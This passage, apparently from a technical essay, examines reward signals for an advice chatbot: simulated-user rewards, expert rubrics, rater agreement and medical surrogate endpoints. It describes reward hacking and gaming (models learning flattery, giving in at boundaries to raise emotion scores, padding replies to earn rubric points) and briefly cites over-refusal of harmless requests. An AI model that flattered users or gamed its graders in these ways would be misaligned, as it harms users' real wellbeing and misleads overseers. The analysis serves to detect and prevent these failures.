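The timing of a survey question matters more for an advice assistant than for a video site. If reassurance wears off after a day, as in the earlier example, a survey at the end of the conversation would record the user's relief, but one sent two days later would find the user worrying again. Wording also matters, because "Did this help?" invites people to report how they feel, while "Do you know what you will do next?" asks about something they can check.

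An assistant that is rewarded in training when users answer "yes, this helped" could learn to end each conversation with a summary of the user's progress, whether or not they have made any.

### Rewards from simulated users

A simulated user can rate every conversation without burdening real people. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese technology company Tencent had one language model play a person with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, this model reasoned about how the person would feel and updated an emotion score between 0 and 100. The conversation lasted up to ten turns, and the final score, divided by 100, was the reward. The researchers used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in 500 supportive scenarios. Qwen's score on a benchmark of simulated conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2,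 close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Wang and colleagues call these rewards "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change in emotion through fixed reasoning steps. Nobody checks them against the feelings of a real person in that conversation. By default, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and evaluation. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the simulator's scores correlate with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships, which supports using it to measure empathy. But scoring ends with the conversation, so the score can't reflect any long-run outcome.

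During training, praise and deep empathy became much more common, with deep empathy rising more than eightfold in the best version. Advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. The researchers see this as progress from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. The little advice that remained in the best version did improve the simulated person's mood, whereas advice had lowered it at the start of training, and a model acting as judge rated the trained versions better at crafting solutions. But in the training instructions, the assistant's goal was to improve a friend's mood or grow closer to them, and the reward measured mood. If a user has been waiting three months for a message, a response with more empathy and little advice could leave them waiting for another three.

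Training with a simulated person who was harder to please produced a worse model. The stricter simulator accepted the assistant's approach 33 per cent of the time instead of 52, and the model trained with it scored 66.4 on the benchmark, compared with 79.2 for the model trained with the more lenient one. It also scored lower when the strict simulator ran the test, at 44.7 against 59.6. The researchers suggest that a reserved simulator gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from.

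*EIBench* adds a score for the simulated user's trust and includes scenes in which the user pushes against a boundary that the assistant should keep. All 15 models it tested scored below zero on those scenes, meaning the simulated user ended up worse off than they began. The benchmark partly allows for this, since success doesn't require the user to be fully satisfied with a refusal. But the score consists only of emotion and trust, so the easiest way to raise it is to give in, unless the simulator's instructions prevent that. Training on the score raised an 8-billion-parameter model from −22.4 to +22.4 overall, but only to +0.2 on the boundary scenes.

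The choice of simulator also affects the results. In *EIBench*, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max placed third of 15 models when it also played the user, but eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro placed second with itself as the user and tenth with Qwen3-Max. Without those self-ratings, the two simulators' rankings correlated at 0.93 with each other, and at 0.82 and 0.70 with human testers' choices. The testers judged conversations on the spot, so their agreement supports using the simulator as a stand-in for immediate preference. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, found that changing the simulator hardly affected sycophancy rates, but that failures on its other measure rose steeply with a stronger simulator. Developers therefore have to check each measure separately.

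*Echo-N1* (2025), a system for empathetic companionship, rewards human-likeness as well as empathy, aiming to make a conversation comparable to chatting with a real person. Neither reward measures whether the user stays in touch with friends.

### The case for following users' choices

Some people would object to searching for anything better than users' choices. Adults decide for themselves whom to ask for advice and when to stop. Economists call the preferences these choices show *revealed preferences*, and a company that trains on them doesn't need its own theory of a good life. Han and colleagues make a version of this argument when they criticise ordinary preference training for optimising what researchers think users want instead of what users themselves signal.

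Developers' guesses about wellbeing can be worse than users' own judgments. Lambert describes chat models from 2023 that refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer because they treated an everyday programming term as a threat of violence. He attributes this largely to the balance that developers chose between safety and other goals. A developer's idea of wellbeing could go wrong in the same way. For example, an assistant that treats every hopeful explanation as denial would insult a user who knows that their partner really is working night shifts.

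This is a good reason not to ignore what users choose, but a weaker reason to train on hearts or session length. A heart means that someone liked one reply, not that they want every later reply to resemble it. Meta's users add hearts to only one reply in a thousand, mostly in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, so a small and unusual set of reactions would shape the replies that everybody gets. Han and colleagues call hearts a practical stand-in for satisfaction, and they kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right about self-control, following people's clicks can also mean overriding what they would choose on reflection. Asking users after they have had time to think respects their autonomy better than relying on either their clicks or the developer's guess.

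### Two rules for choosing

Before adopting a signal, a developer should work out the easiest way for a model to raise it, and prefer signals where doing so also helps the person. Conversation length fails this test because the easiest way to raise it is to leave the user's question open. Hearts and simulated mood fail because affection and praise are enough to raise them. Requests for a different reply are somewhat better. A model can reduce them by giving a satisfactory answer the first time, which is usually helpful, although a user who wants comfort may only be satisfied with comfort. Asking users two days later whether they know what they will do next is better still, because the easiest way to get a "yes" is to help them settle on a next step. That step could still be a bad one, so the limits on harm in the outcome statement have to stay in place.

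The developer should also keep at least one signal out of training as a check, and it should be one that the reward's shortcuts don't also raise. If the reward comes from thumbs-up, hearts are a poor check because flattery raises both. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest two better ones. The developer can count how many people choose to open the app, since longer sessions among fewer visitors are a warning sign. It can also suggest a break mid-session, and if many people leave then, they were probably staying on impulse.

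A check becomes less useful if the company repeatedly uses it to pick the best of many versions, because that is also optimisation, though slower than training. Han and colleagues recommend their heart predictor both as a reward and, alongside other tests, as a gate for releases. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its scores correlated at 0.95 with the hearts users gave. But the team hadn't trained those versions to earn hearts, so the figure doesn't show that the predictor stays accurate for a model trained to raise its scores.

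For the advice assistant, the company could train mainly on raters' comparisons of whole conversations, with a small penalty when users ask for a different reply. The question sent two days later satisfies the first rule best but gets the fewest answers, so it is more useful as a check than as a training signal. About 400 answers for each version would give the company an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 40 per cent in the share of users who know what they will do next. If that share falls while the raters' scores rise, the company should stop training and read the conversations.

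## Using expert judgement as the signal

Contractors who compare whole conversations may still prefer the comforting ones, since most have no training in what repeated reassurance does to people. A relationship counsellor who read the user's 25 conversations would probably notice early that the user keeps asking the same question. Counsellors don't have time to read every conversation, but a panel of them can list what they look for in a *rubric*, and a language model can check every conversation against it.

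### From a panel to an automated grader

OpenAI used a version of this procedure in 2025 to change how ChatGPT answers people who show signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thinking or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote detailed guides to ideal and undesired replies, which it calls taxonomies, and had outside experts review its definitions and policies. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult messages, and others analysed or rated the models' replies. OpenAI used the guides to teach the model and to track its performance.

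A rubric can also be specific to one conversation. According to the conference organiser HLTH (2025), 262 physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical conversations, with one for each of its 5,000 simulated conversations. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. A language model judges whether a reply meets each criterion, one at a time. Each criterion the reply meets adds or subtracts points, and the score is the points earned divided by the total of the positive points.

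Counsellors might write the following rubric for replies to the user whose messages have gone unanswered. Reply A is the earlier "just busy" reply, and reply B is the franker one.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges that the waiting hurts | +4 | No | Yes |
| Mentions how long the silence has lasted | +5 | No | Yes |
| Asks what the user would do if it continued | +7 | No | Yes |
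| Suggests asking the other person directly | +4 | No | No |
| Offers an explanation that nothing in the conversation supports | −8 | Yes | No |

Reply A gets −8 out of a possible 20 points, a score of −0.4, and reply B gets 16, a score of 0.8. Unlike a preference label, the rubric also records why B is better, and it can give both replies a low score.

The company can use this score directly as the reward. It can also train a reward model on scores the counsellors gave by hand, which may capture judgements they find hard to put into words but takes many more of their hours. In both cases, the counsellors should score a few hundred conversations not used to develop the grader, so that the company can compare the grader's scores with theirs.

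### Good care and good results

The rubric describes what counsellors think good care looks like. It doesn't measure whether the user is better off three months later. The physician Avedis Donabedian drew this distinction for medicine in 1966, calling the first *process* and the second *outcome*, and rubrics for chatbots almost always measure process. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) built *VERA-MH* at the mental health company Spring Health to test how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, and they write that it evaluates safety and not effectiveness. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that scores on *HealthBench-Psych*, a set of mental health conversations taken from HealthBench, measure adherence to a rubric and are no evidence that a model is safe or effective as mental health support.

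Process would still be a good proxy if experts could reliably tell from a conversation who would improve, but research on clinicians gives little reason to think they can. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance. Psychotherapists also tend to miss clients who are getting worse. In a 2005 study by Hannan and colleagues, therapists predicted that 3 of 550 clients would end treatment worse off than they began. Forty did, including only one of those three.

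Those therapists had met their clients, while someone rating a chatbot has only a transcript. But developers need raters to judge which of two replies is better for the same person, which is easier than predicting how that person will fare. Most of what determines a client's future lies outside any one session, so a therapist can be bad at prognosis and still judge replies well. The only way to find out whether therapists do is to compare their judgements with real outcomes.

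Experts can judge some criteria from the reply alone. Giving a suicidal person instructions for suicide is unacceptable whatever happens next, and developers should penalise it without waiting for outcome data. The harm of reassurance, however, depends almost entirely on what follows. A psychiatrist whom Jafari and colleagues interviewed said that telling someone they are doing fine might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years, which is nearly the same example as the advice assistant's "just busy".

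### What OpenAI's improvements measured

In OpenAI's 2025 evaluation, clinicians compared replies from the new version of GPT-5 with those from the older GPT-4o. They found 39 per cent fewer undesired replies in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems (n=677), 52 per cent fewer on self-harm and suicide (n=630), and 42 per cent fewer on emotional reliance (n=507). These are relative reductions, and OpenAI does not give the rates behind them, so readers cannot tell how common undesired replies still are. A 39 per cent reduction could be a fall from 50 to 30.5 per cent of replies, or from 10 to 6.1 per cent.

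An automated grader also scored more than 1,000 conversations in each category. On the mental health set, 92 per cent of the new model's replies complied with the taxonomies, up from 27 per cent for the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had released in August. Failures therefore fell by 89 per cent, but this can't be compared directly with the clinicians' 39 per cent because the starting models differ. OpenAI had also taught the new model with the taxonomies that the grader applied, so compliance could rise steeply even if clinicians saw a smaller improvement. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence that replies improved, though they too measure process rather than outcomes.

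### Which conversations the experts judge

Most clinician-built tests concern emergencies rather than everyday problems like that of the advice assistant's user, who is waiting for a text message. In September 2026, OpenAI released a benchmark that covers difficult relationships and ordinary stress as well as crises. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) credits more than 80 licensed experts. The Spanish-language outlet Diario TI describes the design in *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. Of the 1,215 synthetic conversations, 53.5 per cent involve no acute problem. For each conversation, two experts independently wrote criteria, weighted from −10 to +10, and a third reviewed them. OpenAI also consulted 44 adults who had used AI for emotional support, but only about the non-acute conversations. As Diario TI points out, the company designed the test,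 chose its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader and published the results, so the scores are not an independent clinical validation.

The mix of topics in a benchmark can hide serious failures. Flathers and colleagues found that 610 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations concern mental health. The largest group, with 112 conversations, is about mental health around pregnancy and birth, while only 19 are about suicide and self-harm. A model could fail all 19 and lose about 3 per cent of its mental health score. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) used a narrower definition of mental health and counted 332 conversations, of which 26.8 per cent concerned postpartum depression and 4.5 per cent a suicidal crisis. Both analyses support reporting scores by topic.

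Models now seem to do best where the problem is obvious. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published an independent evaluation of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut requests, such as role play about suicide. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a similar pattern in 300 role plays that 50 licensed clinicians designed for the company Mpathic. Long conversations may also be harder. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models as providers of therapy-like support. Their average scores were all below 4 out of 6, and fell as conversations grew longer. But *K-Bench* (2026), published ten months later, reports that current models can perform remarkably well in high-risk conversations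 of up to 20 turns. None of these results show how a model handles a long series of conversations about the same person.

### How often experts agree

OpenAI reports that its clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply 71 to 77 per cent of the time. This sounds high, but two people who guessed would also agree fairly often. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

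κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians agree on 74 per cent of replies. If each calls half the replies desirable, they would agree by chance half the time, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.48. If each calls 80 per cent desirable, chance agreement is 68 per cent and kappa is only 0.19. A company should therefore ask for kappa, or at least for the share of replies that each rater approved. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a grader agreed with experts on 77.9 to 86.8 per cent of counselling dialogues, but kappa was between 0.327 and 0.387. Even on raw agreement, experts aren't necessarily more consistent than other raters. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, who ranked replies to general instructions, agreed 72 to 77 per cent of the time.

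Jafari and colleagues measured how well three certified psychiatrists agreed when rating 360 replies from four models. After a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, the psychiatrists rated each reply on eight factors, using five-point scales with written descriptions. The main statistic was the *intraclass correlation*, which estimates how much of the variation in one rater's scores reflects real differences between replies. It ranged from 0.087, for whether a reply was clear about the limits of AI, to 0.295, for active listening. Values below 0.40 are usually considered poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most on replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thinking, and least on replies about ADHD.

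Spring Health's clinicians agreed with each other far more closely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had three clinicians use an early version of the VERA-MH rubric to rate each of 90 simulated conversations. The clinicians' agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. The automated grader's agreement with their majority verdict was 0.81.

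The form of the questions probably explains much of the gap. The psychiatrists judged how empathetic or correct a reply was, while the Spring Health form broke each judgement into specific behaviours, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one clear question about safety. In the current version, the grader answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, and each answer determines the next question. Belli and colleagues found that splitting the rubric into items made both clinicians and graders more consistent. The Spring Health raters also all worked for the company and received feedback on their consistency after every 30 conversations.

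Agreement also depends on what experts are asked to judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rating emotional support reached a kappa of 0.80 on whether a reply soothed the user, 0.69 on whether it offered a new way of seeing the situation, and only 0.40 on whether it endorsed the user's view. For the advice assistant, weak agreement matters most on endorsement, because the counsellors are there to catch unjustified endorsement.

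### How disagreement weakens the signal

If raters' errors are independent, averaging their scores cancels some of them out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters, where r is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If a single rater's reliability r is 0.4, the average of five raters has a reliability of 5(0.4) / (1 + 4(0.4)), or about 0.77. Jafari and colleagues' figures fit the same formula. Across all factors, one psychiatrist had a reliability of 0.269 and the average of three had 0.525. The panel would need nine psychiatrists to reach 0.75, the level usually called excellent, and 32 to reach it for the factor on the limits of AI.

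Unreliable ratings also make a good proxy look weak. Suppose the quality of advice really correlates at 0.5 with wellbeing three months later. The company observes a smaller correlation, because neither measurement is perfect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the outcome)

If the outcome questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, one rater at 0.4 gives 0.5 × √0.32, or about 0.28.

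| Raters per conversation | Reliability of the average | Observed correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Most of the gain from adding raters comes from the first few. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.28, the company needs about 96 users with known outcomes and one rating for each. With five raters per conversation, it needs only about 49 users, but 245 ratings. More raters per conversation make sense if following up users is the main expense, but if counsellors' time is, the company should collect fewer ratings per conversation and include more users.

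### Disagreements that averaging cannot settle

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the three psychiatrists afterwards and found that they were applying different standards, which contradicts the assumption above that raters share a standard and depart from it only by random error. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. The third put cultural context first, and gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional.

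On that factor, the third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2. The first accepted a reply as long as it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The third gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the first scored 4. Krippendorff's alpha for the factor was −0.203, below the level expected by chance. Alpha can fall below zero when raters use different parts of the scale, as these did, so the negative value doesn't mean that they ranked the replies in opposite orders.

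The average of 4 and 2 is 3, a score that neither psychiatrist would defend. More raters wouldn't help. If three-fifths of a large panel gave a 4 and the rest gave a 2, the average would be 3.2, and with the proportions reversed it would be 2.8. A larger panel would give a more precise measure of the mix of opinions, but whoever recruited the panel would have chosen that mix.

Training on the average of experts' ratings can also make a model follow one expert's standard in full instead of a compromise. Suppose the first psychiatrist rates a reply 4 with or without a reminder that the user is talking to an AI, and the third rates it 2 without the reminder and 5 with it. The reminder raises the average from 3 to 4.5, so a model trained on the average would add it to every reply. It would then be following the third psychiatrist's stricter standard, although the panel never agreed to adopt it.

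Jafari and colleagues doubt that letting experts talk until they agree would work, because long discussion may produce conformity and because, as one psychiatrist put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." They recommend measuring reliability separately for each factor, and asking experts to state their approach before they rate so that the company can keep different approaches separate. Their evidence is limited to three psychiatrists trained in the United States, rating single replies, and they call it a demonstration that such disagreement can occur.

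VERA-MH's high agreement doesn't refute them. Under its rubric, a chatbot loses marks for failing to remind the user that it is an AI, which is close to the third psychiatrist's standard. A clinician who thinks the reminder unnecessary can still report accurately whether it appeared. High agreement therefore shows that clinicians can apply the rule, but it is weak evidence of whether they would have chosen it. Somebody has to decide such questions before the scoring starts. The company behind the advice assistant might have one counsellor who believes in stating doubts plainly and another who thinks people must reach their own conclusions. Rather than average the two, it would do better to pick one approach, or let users pick, and publish the choice.

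### Checking the grader

An automated grader adds its own errors to the experts'. When 100 licensed professionals wrote 2,000 evaluations of answers to real patients' questions, language-model graders rated the models' answers too highly and missed safety concerns that the professionals had raised. Good average agreement with experts can also hide poor agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three graders with clinicians' consensus on replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. The average kappa was 0.66, but it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 on individual criteria.

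Graders may agree on which model is better and still disagree on how good it is. Flathers and colleagues had three graders score 20 models, and the rankings were almost identical. But the most lenient grader scored the models 0.12 higher on average than the strictest, slightly more than the distance between the first-placed model and the fifteenth. A constant difference like this does no harm in training, where only the gaps between replies' scores matter, but if the company has promised to release no version that scores below 0.6, changing the grader could change the decision.

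Agreement among graders also doesn't show whether clinicians would agree with them. The clinicians in HealthBench-Psych judged which conversations belonged in the set but did not rate the replies.

### How a model can game a rubric

A rubric lists features a grader can recognise, and a model can learn to produce them without the care they are meant to indicate. If a criterion gives points for crisis resources, the easiest way to earn them is to add a helpline number to every reply to a sad message. If another gives points for asking about safety, the model can ask someone annoyed about a parking fine whether they are safe. *Development, Validation and AI Chatbot Evaluation* (2026) presents a tool that checks whether replies to adolescents contain the content that clinical guidelines call for. The tool is useful for an audit, but as a reward it would favour long replies that mention everything.

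The VERA-MH rubric penalises several of these shortcuts. A chatbot loses the top rating if it flags a risk that isn't there, repeats safety questions without any sign of increased risk, gives resources in an overwhelming or poorly targeted way, or sounds robotic. The rubric rates these faults as "suboptimal" and missing a real risk as "high potential for harm".

A developer who turned such ratings into a reward would have to put numbers on that difference, and those numbers would determine how often the assistant interrupts people. Suppose the assistant loses 10 points for missing a real risk and 1 point for asking needlessly. It then scores better by asking whenever it thinks the chance of a real risk is above one in 11. If it loses 50 points for missing a risk, it should ask whenever the chance is above one in 51. Clinicians may well want the lower threshold, but they should choose it knowing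 that the assistant will interrupt people more often.

Developers can also game a public benchmark. Belli and colleagues took comments on VERA-MH for 60 days and published the code, including the 100 fictional users played by a language model. Each test generates new conversations, so a model can't memorise the answers, but a developer could still tune it to those 100 users or publish only its best run. Belli and colleagues describe this as a risk and cite Goodhart's law, but report no case of it. Their rubric will also change as clinical opinion does, which makes old and new scores harder to compare but also makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test.

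For the advice assistant, the criterion worth the most points is also the easiest to game. It gives 7 points for asking what the user would do if the silence continued, so a model trained on it could end every reply with that question. Because the grader scores one reply at a time, it would keep awarding the points, even though by the tenth conversation the user would have stopped reading the last line.

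The company can catch this by having counsellors read some of the highest-scoring conversations in full after each round of training, without seeing the scores. If they find poor care in any of these conversations, the rubric has a gap. Here they would probably replace the criterion with two, one for asking the question when nobody has yet asked it and one for following up on the user's earlier answer. They would also give the grader the previous conversations, which contain that answer.

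## Testing whether a proxy predicts the outcome

The counsellors can repair their rubric after every round of training and still not know whether high-scoring conversations leave people better off. To find out, the company has to compare scores with later results. Medicine has been making this kind of comparison the longest, because a trial that waits to see who dies or recovers can take years, while a blood test or heart trace takes minutes. Medical researchers use the term *surrogate* for a quick measurement that might replace the final result. A trial in the late 1980s showed how badly a surrogate can mislead.

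### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so doctors hoped they would also save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to the trial database Veeva, 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987 and planned to randomise 4,400. Doctors first gave each patient a drug openly, and randomised only those whose extra beats it suppressed. These patients then received either the drug or a placebo, without knowing which. The investigators therefore already knew that the drugs improved the proxy, the number of extra beats, in the people they were studying.

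In April 1989, the investigators stopped both drugs early because too many patients taking them were dying. Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, reported that the final totals after an average of ten months were 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the encainide comparison | 432 | 425 |
| Patients in the flecainide comparison | 323 | 318 |
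| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated, and most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Other early measurements did not reveal the harm either, because fainting, heart failure, angina and other non-fatal events were about equally common in both groups. The investigators could not explain how the drugs had caused the deaths.

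The investigators carried on with a third drug, moricizine, and changed the protocol to enrol patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who took a placebo or nothing. They stopped that part of the trial early too, in August 1991.

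### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice published a condition that a surrogate should meet before it replaces the final outcome. Given the surrogate, the treatment should carry no further information about the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Once a patient's surrogate value is known, knowing which treatment they received should not improve the prediction of their outcome. Extra heartbeats failed this test. The drugs reduced them, so if fewer extra beats had meant fewer deaths regardless of treatment, patients on the drugs would have died less often than patients on placebo, but they did not.

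*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) separates the criterion into two conditions. The treatment's whole effect on the outcome must pass through the surrogate, and nothing unmeasured can influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly for an advice assistant. Reassurance can affect a user's life in ways that a session rating doesn't measure, and users with supportive friends may both give higher ratings and do better later, whatever the assistant writes.

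Since few surrogates capture everything, Laurence Freedman and two colleagues proposed in 1992 to measure how much of the effect a surrogate captures:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect of treatment with the surrogate held fixed / total effect of treatment)

If a treatment improves the outcome by 10 points overall, but by only 4 points among people with the same surrogate value, the proportion explained is 0.6. It would be 1 for a perfect surrogate and 0 for a useless one.

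### How a good sign can point the wrong way

The same failure could happen with the advice assistant. Let V be how strongly a version of the assistant validates what the user already believes, S the user's rating of the session, and Y a score for how the user is doing three months later. Suppose that

S = 3 + 0.5V + other influences unrelated to V

Y = 0.4S − 0.6V

Users like validation, so each unit of V adds half a point to the average rating. At any given level of validation, users who give higher ratings also do better later, perhaps because they received clearer advice. But validation does harm that the rating doesn't measure, such as leading users to put off a conversation they need to have.

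| | Plain style (V = 0) | Validating style (V = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Outcome for users who rate the session 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Outcome for users who rate the session 4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Average outcome | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Within either style, users who give a 4 do better than users who give a 3. A company that relied on this pattern would multiply the 0.5-point rise in ratings by 0.4 and predict that the validating style improves the outcome by 0.2. But with the rating held fixed, validation lowers the outcome by 0.6, so its true effect is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The proportion explained is therefore 1 − (−0.6/−0.4) = −0.5.

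The value is negative, which a true proportion can't be, because the two effects of validation have opposite signs. It can also exceed 1. If the direct harm were 0.1 instead of 0.6, the total effect would be a gain of 0.1 and the proportion explained would be 2. The rating would then get the direction right but predict twice the real gain. The measure is also unstable when the total effect is small, because the formula divides by that effect. It is more useful for flagging a poor proxy than for approving a good one.

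Statisticians call the main example a *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate is positively related to the outcome, but the treatment worsens the outcome. Correlating ratings with outcomes may not expose it, even in a large dataset covering users of many versions. If validation and the other influences on ratings each have a standard deviation of 1, outcomes across all these users rise by 0.16 for each extra point of rating, even though more validation would make people worse off.

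In this example, the paradox arises because validation harms users through a path that bypasses the rating. Confounding can produce the paradox without such a path. Suppose that feeling good about a session makes people slightly less likely to act on their problem, but that users with supportive friends both give higher ratings and do better later. Ratings and outcomes are then positively correlated because of the friends, even though a version that raises ratings makes outcomes worse.

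The paradox can occur even if higher ratings improve the average user's outcome, because a new version can raise ratings among users whose outcomes don't depend on them and lower ratings among users whose outcomes do. Suppose a flattering version adds a point to the ratings of 80 per cent of users, whose ratings have no effect on their later outcomes. The other 20 per cent dislike flattery and rate it a point lower. They follow advice only if they think well of it, so each extra point of rating improves their outcome by a full point. The average rating rises by 0.6, and an extra point of rating improves the average user's outcome by 0.2, but the average outcome falls by 0.2.

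### Combining several early measurements

A company can reduce the risk of missing a harmful path by measuring more than one thing early on. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into a single prediction of the late outcome. Their method needs two sets of data. The older set contains early measurements S, background characteristics X such as age, and the final outcome Y, and it doesn't have to come from an experiment. The other set comes from a new randomised experiment that has recorded S and X but is too recent to have recorded Y. The analyst uses the older data to fit the surrogate index:

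μ(S, X) = average Y among people with early measurements S and characteristics X

The analyst then calculates μ for everyone in the new experiment and compares the groups:

estimated effect = average μ with the new version − average μ with the old version

If the predicted WHO-5 score averages 62 with the new version of the assistant and 60 with the old one, the estimated effect is 2 points.

The method relies on randomisation and two further assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states formally. *Surrogacy* means that Prentice's criterion holds for all the early measurements taken together, among people with the same background characteristics. *Comparability* means that people with the same early measurements and characteristics have the same expected outcome in the older data as in the new experiment.

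Athey and colleagues applied the index to a California job-training programme for welfare recipients with nine years of employment records. They could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years using only the first year and a half of employment data. The standard error would have been 35 per cent smaller than with the full nine years of outcomes, because the index leaves out later changes in employment unrelated to the programme.

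The validation example shows why extra measurements can help. Suppose validation harms users only by making them less likely to settle their question. Let M be a score for their progress toward settling it, collected by the company after two weeks. Each unit of validation lowers M by 0.5, and each point of M adds 1.2 to the later outcome. The equation for the outcome becomes Y = 0.4S + 1.2M, with no separate term for validation. For one more unit of validation, an index that uses only the rating predicts a gain of 0.2, while an index that uses both measurements predicts the correct loss of 0.4 (0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4).

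Adding more measurements does not remove confounding, however. A person with plenty of free time, for example, will use an app more both this week and next year, whatever the company changes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, many of whom doubted that the assumptions hold on their platforms. It also cites a 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music-streaming service, in which several methods based on observational data misjudged the long-term effect of advertising and sometimes got its direction wrong. An index's margin of error covers chance but not hidden confounding, so the index can also look more certain than it is.

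The job-training comparison was also easier than the assistant's because a training programme ends, whereas a new version of an assistant keeps talking to people after the company has taken its early measurements. A survey from week two can't capture the effects of what the assistant does in week eight. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* adapts the method for treatments that stay in place by letting the predicted outcome depend on the treatment as well as on early metrics and user attributes. The adapted method outperformed existing ones on two experiments at the messaging service WeChat, each with more than a million users.

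Even with these problems, an index can be much better than a single early number. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes how *The Boston Globe* used one to decide which subscribers to offer discounts. From the second month on, the index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on revenue over 18 months. A discount policy optimised directly for revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy. Sigerson and colleagues add that the comparison between the index-based policy and one trained on the true long-term outcome had low statistical power, so their similar results are only weak evidence that the two policies perform equally well.

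### Does the effect on the proxy predict the effect on the outcome?

A more direct check is to see whether the changes that improved the proxy in many past experiments also improved the outcome. Medical researchers do this by pooling randomised trials that measured both. They plot each trial as a point on a graph, with its effect on the proxy on one axis and its effect on the outcome on the other. If past versions of the advice assistant had differed only in validation, their points would lie on a downward-sloping line, with the outcome falling by 0.8 for each one-point rise in ratings. This would reveal the paradox, which was not visible in the correlation across users.

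Chance can also make effects on the proxy and the outcome look related when they aren't. If a version happens to get more cheerful users than the version it is compared with, both its ratings and its later outcomes will look better. Sigerson and colleagues point out that fake experiments, in which an analyst reshuffles who belongs to which group, also produce strong relationships between metrics. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves, then measure the effect on the proxy in one half and on the outcome in the other. The true effects are the same in both halves, but the chance differences in one half are unrelated to those in the other.

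Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, ran this kind of check on 1,098 test versions from 200 Netflix experiments on personalisation algorithms. They used a metric's values in each member's first 14 days to predict its daily average over 63 days, then compared the conclusions from these predictions with those from the full 63 days of data. They report that the conclusions agreed about 95 per cent of the time.

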